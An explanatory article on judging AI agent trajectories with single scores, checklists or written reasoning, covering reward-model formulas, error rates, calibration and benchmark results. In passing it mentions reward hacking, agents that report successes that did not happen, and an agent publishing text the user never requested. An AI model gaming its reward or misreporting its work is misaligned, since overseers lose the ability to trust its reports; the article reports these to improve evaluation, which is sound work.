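# Judging AI agents with written justifications, single scores or checklists

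## What is being judged and the three forms of judgment

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It receives an instruction, looks at a web page, a code repository or a desktop, chooses an action such as a click or a command, sees the result, and repeats this until it stops. Developers need to know whether an attempt succeeded so they can compare agents, pick the best of several attempts, and train new agents. People cannot read every attempt, so developers often use another model, called the judge, to evaluate them. Some judges give a single score, some decide each requirement on a checklist separately, and some write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

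### Why an agent's attempt is hard to judge

A judge reads the trajectory: the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did, and of what came back. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from agents that work in a web browser and had experts label them. They define a trajectory as a sequence

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

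where oᵢ is what the browser shows at step i, aᵢ is the action the agent takes there, and rᵢ is the reason the agent writes for it. The agent's own account therefore sits in the record next to the facts, and the two can differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the case of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

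Length is the most obvious difficulty. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tests judges on recordings of people doing desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded both tasks. The researchers then swapped the recordings, so each shows competent work that doesn't quite match its instruction. In one 115-step item, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. The person recolours and exports it as instructed, so a judge will notice the mismatch only by checking the shape itself.

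Evidence can also be hard to find in a long trajectory. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, list five collections of failed agent runs whose median records range from 2,400 to 286,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). The evidence that explains a failure is often sparse and far from the point where the failure shows. Finding the cause requires more than deciding pass or fail, but a judge has to search the same kind of record. A trajectory can also be too large for some models to load. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, gave judges whole desktop trajectories at about 145,000 input tokens per task. Some requests held hundreds of screenshots, and of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family could accept them.

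Some actions cannot be undone. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrongly submitted web form, which a verdict at the end of the attempt comes too late to stop. There is also rarely one correct route. An agent may search or browse first, or fix a bug in either of two files, so a judge cannot simply compare the trajectory with a reference answer.

### When a program can decide

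Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real bug reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a proposed change counts as a solution only if the tests that exposed the problem now pass and the tests for the rest of the code still pass. In *τ-bench* (2024), where agents serve simulated customers, a program compares the final state of a database with the state the task should produce. This comparison is fair because the designers did the extra work of writing each task so that only one final state is possible.

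Few real requests come with that guarantee. A spreadsheet can be right with its rows in several orders, but a script that checks for one order will reject the others. One task in AgentRewardBench asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly names Acadia in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name. Across that benchmark, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts counted as successes. Test suites have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, which found that at least 59.4% of those audited had faulty tests that reject working solutions. The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the full set may be much lower.

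A script also misses whatever its author did not think to forbid. One AgentHorizon item runs to 195 steps and reaches its goal, but along the way it publishes changelog text that the user never requested. (Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, missed it too and passed the attempt.)

When no script can judge an attempt, someone has to read the trajectory. People are the usual standard, but they are slow. Annotators for OSWorld-Pro spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, labelling every step. Model judges are a cheap substitute, but in AgentRewardBench they erred in the opposite direction from the scripts, by accepting attempts that experts rejected. None of the twelve judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted attempts that experts also accepted, while the official rules reached 83.8%. In one case, the user told the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box.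 The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Those judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, but the 2026 results from AgentHorizon show that newer ones still pass attempts of this kind.

### One attempt, three answers

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to book a refundable train ticket for under 80 euros and to email the receipt. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 74 euros, emails the receipt and reports success. The attempt failed because the ticket is non-refundable, even though almost everything else in the trajectory looks right.

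A scalar reward model, which is trained to output only a single number, might give this attempt 0.81. Somebody has to choose the cut-off for a pass, and with a cut-off of 0.8 the attempt passes. The score also doesn't show the reason behind it, which could be the fare type, a clumsy search or uncertainty.

A checklist judge takes the requirements one at a time, from a list that a person or another model wrote beforehand:

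| Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|
| The agent bought a train ticket for the requested journey | yes |
| The ticket cost less than 80 euros | yes |
| The ticket is refundable | no |
| The agent emailed the receipt | yes |

Three of four items hold, and the table shows which one does not. The result depends heavily on the formula used to combine the ticks. An average gives 0.75, which looks like a decent attempt, but a rule that every item must hold gives a fail. A checklist is one kind of rubric, a written set of criteria. It is what *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls an "atomic" rubric, which reduces each criterion to a yes/no question, as opposed to an "analytic" one, which grades several dimensions of quality.

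A reasoning judge generates text first and decides at the end of it. It might write:

> The agent bought a ticket for the right journey at 74 euros and emailed the receipt. The user also asked for a refundable ticket, but the fare page listed this fare as non-refundable when the agent paid, and the agent did not change it. The verdict is fail.

Here a reader can check the written justification against the fare page. But the example favors this format because it assumes the judge found the unmet condition. The judge in the cereal case also gave reasons, but they described a purchase that never took place. A checklist judge can also tick "refundable" by mistake, and a scalar model can correctly return 0.12.

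### Steps and whole attempts, one candidate or two

All three answers above are outcome judgments, in which the judge looks at the finished attempt. A process judgment concerns a single step in the attempt, such as the click that pays for the ticket. The difference matters in practice when an action is irreversible, because a process judge can object before the click and save the user 74 euros.

A judge that assesses steps during a live run also has less information. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed each step using only the information the agent had at that point, as they would in live use. Human reviewers who could see the whole trajectory then checked the judges' objections and found that some were premature complaints about reasonable intermediate steps.

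The two kinds of judgment can differ on the same attempt, for example when an agent reaches the right result by a bad route. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the judge is for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward signals, notes that if the standard is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer with flawed steps is a mistake. The meaning of "process" also varies. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use it for a score on the finished attempt that does not penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full process credit and fails on outcome. This score is useful, but it does not show which single step to take next.

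A pointwise judge looks at one candidate alone. A pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one, even if neither is good. If one attempt bought the 74-euro ticket and another bought a refundable ticket for 95 euros, a pairwise judge must still choose between them, although both attempts failed.

Many systems use judges for best-of-N selection, in which the agent produces N candidates, either whole attempts or single next actions, and the system keeps the one the judge prefers. This is harder than a single comparison because the judge must prefer the correct candidate to every alternative. WebArbiter tested judges on web actions, with four wrong alternatives to each correct one. GPT-4o-mini preferred the correct action in 82.6% of the pairs on average, but ranked it above all four alternatives only 56.9% of the time.

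### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with human reference labels on the same trajectories. These labels also contain errors. When a second expert relabelled part of AgentRewardBench, they agreed with the original labels on success in 89.3% of cases. Agreement also depends on the question. In OSWorld-Pro, two independent annotators almost always agreed on which subgoal a step was meant to achieve (Cohen's κ of 0.987, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). κ was lower, at 0.847, for whether that subgoal was feasible.

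Against such labels a judge can go wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts an attempt that failed, and a false fail rejects one that succeeded. The rates are conditional probabilities:

false-pass rate = P(judge accepts | attempt failed)

false-fail rate = P(judge rejects | attempt succeeded)

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, hides both when one class is rare. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its tasks, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on successful attempts and the accuracy on failed ones:

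balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-pass rate + false-fail rate) / 2

The judge that rejects everything now scores 50%, the same as a coin. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a realistic case with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses; its rival catches 57% and clears 92%. Accuracy favours the rival, 0.90 to 0.85, because harmless responses dominate the sample. Balanced accuracy favours the judge that catches more, 0.81 to 0.75. (In pairwise tests the problem hardly arises, and plain accuracy will do.)

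They also show that if a judge makes mistakes at the same rates on two agents, the measured gap in their success rates equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 80% has a J of 0.6, so a true ten-point lead is measured as six points.

Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences in the kinds of errors judges make, as AgentHorizon shows. On its harder tasks, with the whole trajectory in one request, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.4%. Qwen wrongly passed 38.5% of the failed attempts and wrongly failed 6.2% of the good ones, while Gemini wrongly passed 15.3% and wrongly failed 30.0%. Gemini would therefore be much better for collecting clean training examples, while Qwen would be better when it is important not to discard good attempts.

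### Real judges mix the forms

The WebArbiter paper treats scalar models, checklists and its own reasoning judge as three separate kinds, and presents the reasoning judge as the remedy for the weaknesses of the other two. Working systems can combine these forms. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a reasoning judge for chatbot replies. On conversational questions, it first writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights, compares the two replies against the rubric and then names a winner. A checklist judge may also write a line of feedback before ticking each item. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built for agents scores a weighted rubric, justifies the points in writing, adds them up to a number between 0 and 1, and gives a separate yes or no on the outcome. One of the older judges in AgentRewardBench writes out its reasoning and ends with a rating from 1 to 5, and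 the software counts a 4 or a 5 as success.

The 0.81 in the train-ticket example could have come from a trained scalar model, a weighted checklist or the last line of a paragraph. The format of the final answer reveals little about how the judge reached it. A designer chooses whether the judge writes anything before it decides, whether it decides each requirement separately, who writes the requirements and when, and whether a formula or the judge combines the parts. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, along with the underlying model and its training data, so one named format may win more because of those changes than because of the format itself.

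## Judging an agent with a single score

To get a single score for an agent's attempt, developers can train a model on pairs of attempts so that the better one scores higher, train it on attempts labelled as successes or failures, or ask a general-purpose language model for a rating. The same score, such as 0.8, means different things depending on the method.

### Learning from comparisons

Training often starts from choices between two candidates. The developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number, r, and adjusts the model until preferred candidates get higher numbers. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models usually connect these numbers to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

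P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. In the train-ticket example, suppose the model gives 1.2 to an attempt that bought a refundable ticket and 0.4 to the one that bought the non-refundable ticket. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person would prefer the first attempt. Training then lowers this loss, averaged over all pairs:

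loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the person preferred the first attempt, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the model gets a larger correction.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69 and the same loss, so neither zero nor any other score has a fixed meaning. When every pair compares two attempts at the same task, adding 5 to every score on one task also leaves the loss unchanged. The same score can therefore go with a good attempt at one task and a bad attempt at another.

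Anyone who wants a pass threshold therefore has to set it with labelled attempts, ideally from the same agent and the same kind of task. In an invented example with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, a cut-off of 0.5 might accept 95 successes and 30 failures, while a cut-off of 1.5 might accept 70 successes and 8 failures. The better cut-off depends on whether false passes or false fails do more harm.

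### Learning from labels

Some developers of judges for software agents skip the pairs. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained theirs on single trajectories that test suites had already marked as solved or unsolved. The prompt contains the whole trajectory and the final code change, and asks whether the agent resolved the user's request. The model learns to answer with one token, YES or NO. In use, the software reads the probabilities of both tokens instead of the answer:

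score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

The score keeps information that a yes-or-no answer loses, since 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as YES. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the sampled yes or no as a one-bit version of the score, which produces many ties and discards most of the ranking information.

Labels also give the scale a fixed meaning. A score of 0.7 should mean that about 70% of attempts with that score succeed, though a developer has to check this. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups attempts by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its attempts that succeeded. Shum and colleagues found an error of 0.481 in a version trained on 500 examples, about seven times the error of a version trained on 100,000.

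They also compared two early versions that improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One was three times better calibrated, and its scores separated solved from unsolved attempts well enough to set a cut-off. The other gave some failed attempts high scores and some successful ones low scores. So a judge that selects well can still be poor at deciding pass or fail.

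### Asking a language model for a rating

The cheapest route to set up needs no training. A developer asks a language model to rate an attempt from 1 to 9, and software takes the digit that the model writes. But the model first assigns a probability to every possible digit, and software that can read those probabilities can compute the expected value:

score = Σ x · p(x)

Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8, and gives another a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 4. Both attempts have a most likely score of 7, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that keeping only the most likely score discards part of the judge's assessment. Sampling a score also adds noise, because the first attempt would get an 8 in about four runs out of ten.

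Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected value of a judge's score with its most likely score on pairs of chatbot replies with known human preferences. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 9 without writing reasons, using the expected value raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected value picked the right reply 72% of the time. Even with 99 points available, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of the pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that probability-weighted scores usually did better, and that the best score range varied with the judge and the dataset.

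Ties do the most damage in best-of-N selection, where they make the choice between top-scoring replies random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar replies to the same prompt ended in a tie. Picking the top-scoring reply out of four achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice.

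However, the model could often tell the tied replies apart. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two replies directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the improvement captured from 21.1% to 61.2%.

The study also shows that a weak judge can do well on a routine check, correlation with reference scores across a whole dataset. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 recognizing which prompts tended to get good replies. The study used chat replies, but a judge of agents could likewise look good by recognizing easy tasks, which would not help it choose between attempts at the same task.

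A developer can calculate an expected value only if the provider exposes the token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* examines a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for nine digits but may cut off part of a 100-point scale. Without the probabilities, a developer can average several sampled ratings, but has to pay for each one.

### Combining step scores

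A judge that scores every step produces a list of numbers, and someone has to choose a formula that turns the list into a score for the attempt. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

The mean and the product rank the first attempt higher, while the minimum ranks the second higher. Which ranking is better depends on which step scored 0.4, and none of the three formulas takes that into account. The minimum gives the better ranking if that step was the click that paid for a non-refundable ticket, while the mean does if it was a clumsy search that did no harm.

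These differences become large on long trajectories. In a 121-step recording, the median length in AgentHorizon, 120 steps at 0.95 and one disastrous step at 0.05 still give a mean of 0.94. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, but it penalizes an agent for doing a long task, since 121 steps at 0.99 each multiply to 0.30. The minimum does not shrink with length in this way, but one mistakenly low score from the judge sets the result for the whole attempt, and a longer attempt gives the judge more chances to make that mistake. Both the minimum and the product also penalize an error that the agent later corrected, such as selecting the wrong fare and changing it before paying.

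### Scalar models built for agents

In *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built Similar, a model that scores the individual steps an agent takes on websites, phones and desktops. They collected 10,000 trajectories by having GPT-4o attempt tasks from four benchmarks. To label a step without human annotators, they let the agent continue from that point several times and used the share of continuations that reached the correct end as the step's "odds of success". They also used these simulations to score how far the step advanced the task (helpfulness) and how much it shortened the remaining path (efficiency). GPT-4o then judged whether the step was relevant to the instruction and coherent with the step before it.

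The researchers made 110,000 pairs of actions from these scores and used 78,000 for training. They first trained the model to predict all five scores. They then froze it and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small network that weights the five scores according to the instruction. The final output is the weighted sum, so high scores for relevance and coherence can offset a low score for odds of success. They score a whole trajectory by averaging its step scores, which has the weakness just described.

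On the test pairs, Similar picked the better action 60.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the same base model without the training. The comparison is hard to interpret because the base model did worse than guessing, which should give about 50%. Ties or unusable answers probably counted as errors.

The tests on live tasks are more informative. When Miao and colleagues used Similar to guide a search over possible actions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 25.4% to 34.6% on Android World, a set of phone tasks, and from 10.8% to 16.5% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Beyond eight candidates per step, the gains levelled off or reversed. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures do not show how much the method would help a current agent.

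SWE-RM, the model that Shum and colleagues trained on YES and NO labels, scores whole attempts at fixing software. The researchers collected more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000 usable ones. They then ran two coding agents 32 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing the attempt that SWE-RM scored highest for each task raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

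Context length and the amount of training data both mattered a great deal. A version that could read only 32,000 tokens could score just 12.5% of the trajectories, and selection with it reached 67.4%. With room for 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%. For models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, adding candidates sometimes made selection worse, because a single failed attempt with an inflated score can be chosen over better ones.

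The training labels and the final results both came from test suites. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found many faulty tests, so some of these gains may reflect agreement with the tests rather than better code.

### What a single number does well

A single score is fast to produce because the judge writes almost nothing. SWE-RM, for example, outputs one token. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring model, or critic, for coding agents. It took 1.1 seconds per piece of work, against 17.0 seconds for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 producing the same annotations. They timed only ten examples, and part of the gap comes from the critic being a much smaller model. Any judge still has to read the trajectory, which can take longer than writing the judgment when the trajectory is long.

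A continuous score can also separate attempts that cruder methods leave tied. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar judge with tests written by another model, using 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct change from the top-ranked incorrect one. Tests alone selected a correct change for 43.7% of the tasks, and the scalar judge alone for 42.8%. Combining them raised this to 51.0%, because the tests supplied direct evidence and the score broke the ties. The agent had produced at least one correct change for 64.4% of the tasks, so the combined method failed to select an available correct change for 13.4% of them all.

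Scores also let an agent stop retrying a task once an attempt scores above a threshold. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on 148 tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. With a threshold of 0.5, their best critic needed 1.35 attempts on average, and they report a success rate 17.7 points above random selection. The saving in attempts is clear, but the gain in success is less certain, because a critic that did worse than chance when picking the best of eight still showed a gain of 12.9 points by the same measure.

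Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase a numerical reward, so it can use a single score directly. The agent may then learn to raise the score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

### Where single scores go wrong

A single score comes without a reason, so a developer who wants to fix an agent, or who disagrees with the score, has no reasoning to check. Chen and colleagues, who trained the reasoning judge RM-R1, describe scalar models as direct and often effective, but opaque. The agent also lacks an explanation it can use, so Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, built a judge that writes a critique for the agent to act on before giving its score. Scoring each step narrows the search for a problem to a particular step, but doesn't explain why that step received its score.

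A single score can also hide one serious fault among many things done well. This is easy to see when a formula takes the mean, but it can also happen when a model scores the whole attempt at once, as with the 0.81 for the non-refundable ticket. A developer can test for it by copying a successful trajectory, changing one decisive fact, such as the fare type on the payment page, and scoring both versions. If the score barely changes, the judge is giving that fact too little weight.

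Scalar models also respond to features that merely tend to accompany quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between score and reply length for several models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.37 for one 8-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for another. Longer replies may be better, so a correlation alone does not prove a bias. A more informative test is whether longer attempts still score higher than shorter ones with the same human label.

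An agent's confident language may mislead a judge. Jain and colleagues examined a wrong code change that their judge accepted, and found that the judge gave the most attention to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the problem and that the fix worked. When they trained a version of the judge on only the final code, selection performance fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, which they take as evidence that the judge relied on the agent's commentary. But the rest of the trajectory also contains legitimate evidence, such as the output of programs that the agent ran, and removing only the agent's thoughts lowered performance by just 1.4 points. This suggests that the judge got most of its extra information from elsewhere in the trajectory, although the example shows that confident language can accompany a false pass. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) also caution in *SWE-World* that scores of this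 kind can be sensitive to long, noisy trajectories.

A judge may also stop working when the tasks or the agent change. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained one critic only on benchmark tasks, then tested it on real work, where they measured how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. The critic's AUC, the probability that it scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one, was 0.45, while guessing would give 0.5. Their best critic trained with real-world data reached 0.69.

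A critic can also fail when only the model behind the agent changes. One critic trained only on real outcomes improved best-of-4 selection by 7.0 points over random choice when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made it 8.1 points worse when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Also training the critic to predict 24 described behaviours, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, gave gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively. But another version trained with these extra labels did worse than random choice when selecting among eight attempts from the two agents combined.

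The critic's output doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because the critic still returns a plausible number for every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend monitoring the distribution of scores for drift. That can catch a sudden shift, but the critic can start ranking attempts wrongly while the distribution stays the same. Developers therefore also need to label a fresh sample of attempts whenever the agent or its tasks change.

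## Judging an agent against a checklist

To build a checklist judge, someone writes the items, decides how much each one counts, and marks any that an attempt must meet. A model then checks every item against the trajectory, and a formula combines the answers.

### Writing the items

A good checklist item states one requirement about something observable and can be answered yes or no from the record alone. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this standard in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* when they built RuVerBench, a collection of checklist items with human verdicts. They removed items that depended on taste, needed outside information, or combined several independent conditions. About 6% of their initial items were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or a source, so nobody could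 say whether an answer met it.

LifeSearch, a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, has similar rules for checklist items. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to name the entities and dates in each item so that a judge can understand it without reading the others. The experts also put the correct fact into the item so that the judge doesn't have to look it up. If the user asks for about 100 words, the item gives an accepted range, such as 80 to 120. If several answers would satisfy the user, the item should not require a specific one.

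Applied to the train-ticket task, these rules lead to changes like the following:

| Weak item | Problem | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a refundable ticket for under 80 euros | Two conditions share one answer | Separate items for the refund terms and the price |
| The agent handled the receipt properly | "Properly" has no fixed meaning | The agent emailed the receipt to the user |
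| The agent planned to email the receipt | A plan is not a result | The agent emailed the receipt to the user |
| The agent clicked the "flexible fares" filter | Other routes lead to the same ticket | The ticket is refundable |

The judge also needs rules about evidence. Peng and colleagues told their human annotators to look at both the agent's action and what it returned. The annotators accepted paraphrases, but they answered yes only if they found positive evidence, not just because they saw no violation.

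Good checklist items take a lot of work to write. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. LifeSearch has 4,014 items for 203 tasks, and building it took more than 4,500 hours of human work. A language model can derive a checklist from the user's instruction with almost no human work, but it may guess wrongly about what the task involves. A common compromise is for a model to draft the items and people to correct them. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MYPCBENCH* for 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop. A coding agent drafted the items, and at least two of the researchers reviewed each task, running it to confirm that every item could be checked from a screenshot.

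### Choosing weights and must-pass items

The usual way to combine the answers is a weighted pass rate:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the attempt meets item i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the item's weight. In the train-ticket example, where only the refund item fails, the score depends on how the developer treats that failure:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All four items count equally | 3/4 = 0.75 |
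| The refund item has weight 3, the others weight 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| The refund item is a must-pass item | 0 |

Giving a checklist item a larger weight lowers the score of an attempt that fails it, but passing other items can still make up for part of the failure. A must-pass item prevents this by setting the score to 0 whenever the attempt fails it. Because one mistaken verdict can then give a good attempt a score of 0, must-pass items should be few, and the judge should be able to check them reliably.

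The way a developer splits the requirements into items also implicitly weights them. Suppose the developer splits the item about the journey into four, for the origin, destination, date and time. The same failed attempt now meets six of seven items and scores 0.86 with equal weights. Similarly, two items that test the same fact count it twice.

In LifeSearch, experts give each item a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. They also label items "must have" or "nice to have", but the label appears only in the judge's prompt, not in the scoring formula, so a report can miss a must-have item and still score well. One report met 14 of its 18 items (78%) but scored only 60% because the items it missed had above-average weights.

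MyPCBench measures agents by a weighted score and by the share of tasks on which they met every checklist item. Claude Opus 4.6 had a weighted score of 81.8% but met every item on only 55.4% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model, had a weighted score of 42.5% and met every item on 7.6%. Tracking an agent's progress by the second measure alone would lose a lot of information. But the weighted score counts a half-finished task as half a success, so someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result needs the second measure.

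### Checking each item against the whole record

MyPCBench shows how developers now judge long trajectories against a checklist. It has 1,191 checklist items, an average of 6.5 per task, with 3 to 13 for each task. The software calls the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately for each item. The judge receives the user's request, that one item, the full list of actions and every screenshot, up to 100. It explains its reasoning, citing particular steps, and ends with "success" or "failure".

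The prompt includes rules for several ambiguous cases. A filter or form entry counts only if a screenshot confirms it. An item fails if the agent met the requirement but later undid it, or if something outside the agent's control, such as a CAPTCHA, kept the agent from meeting it. The judge must ignore every requirement except the one it is checking.

Judging each item in a separate call keeps the judge's attention on one question, but the judge has to reread the screenshots every time. With 6.5 items and 100 screenshots, it reads 650 screenshots for one attempt. Many providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, so the order of the prompt affects the cost. MyPCBench puts the item before the action history and the screenshots, so little of the input can be reused between calls. The coding prompt in RuVerBench puts the trajectory before the item, so most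 of the input can be reused.

LifeSearch judges only the final report, which is much shorter than a desktop trajectory but has about 20 items to check. To choose a judge, Wang and colleagues had experts label 402 items from 20 reports and tried 11 configurations of four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort did best, agreeing with the experts on 84.25% of the items. More reasoning effort did not help this model, but it helped others, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose agreement rose from 75.6% with reasoning off to 82.4% with high effort.

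### Scoring single steps with Web-Shepherd

A checklist can also guide an agent during a task. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to judge a web agent's next action. The judge first turns the user's instruction into a short list of subgoals, usually four or five for a harder task. For each proposed action, it then writes a paragraph of feedback and labels every subgoal "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

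The subgoals are deliberately coarse. For example, setting two search filters is a single "filtering" subgoal, so the order of the clicks doesn't matter. To create training data, the researchers gave GPT-4o the instruction and a human's successful trajectory and asked it to write the checklist. They also collected actions that other models proposed at the same steps, and used rules to discard any that might have been valid alternatives.

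The software reads the probabilities of the labels instead of the labels themselves. For a checklist with L items, the score of an action is:

score = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

Kim and colleagues sample five responses and average the scores. In an invented example, the ticket agent has found the right journey and proposes to open the list of refundable fares. The judge might give these probabilities:

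| Subgoal | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the requested journey | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Choose a refundable fare under 80 euros | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pay for the ticket | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Email the receipt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The mean is 1.53 / 4 = 0.38. The score is low because most of the task still lies ahead, so on its own it is little evidence of whether the action is good. It is more useful when the judge compares it with the score of another action at the same point. If the agent instead proposed selecting a non-refundable fare, the second item might fall to 0.14 while the others stayed the same. The mean would then be 0.29, and the software would choose the first action.

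Both details of the formula help. Adding the "In Progress" label raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at picking the right action out of five from 33.5% to 40.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd, reading the probabilities instead of the written labels raised accuracy from 60.7% to 77.0% with one response, and using five responses raised it to 81.2%.

To test whether the checklist itself helps, the researchers had general-purpose models judge the same actions with and without one. The table shows how often each judge ranked the correct action first among five, as a range across four test sets. Random guessing would give 20%.

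| Judge | No checklist | Checklist by the judge | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6–16% | 30–32% | 39–43% |
| GPT-4o | 26–38% | 32–39% | 47–54% |
| Web-Shepherd (8 billion) | not tested | 76–94% | 80–96% |

The reference checklists helped both general-purpose models a great deal, but part of the gain may come from having fewer ties. The judges without a checklist gave a rating from 1 to 5, which produces more ties than an average over several items. Ties probably explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing. The quality of the checklist also matters. On one of the four test sets, GPT-4o scored 53.6% with the reference checklist, 37.7% with none and 34.8% with its own.

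The checklist also made a difference on 165 live web tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 23.6% of them with no judge. When it also judged five candidate actions at each step, its success rate fell to 15.8% without a checklist but was 24.2% with one, barely above its rate with no judge. With the trained 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose to 34.5%.

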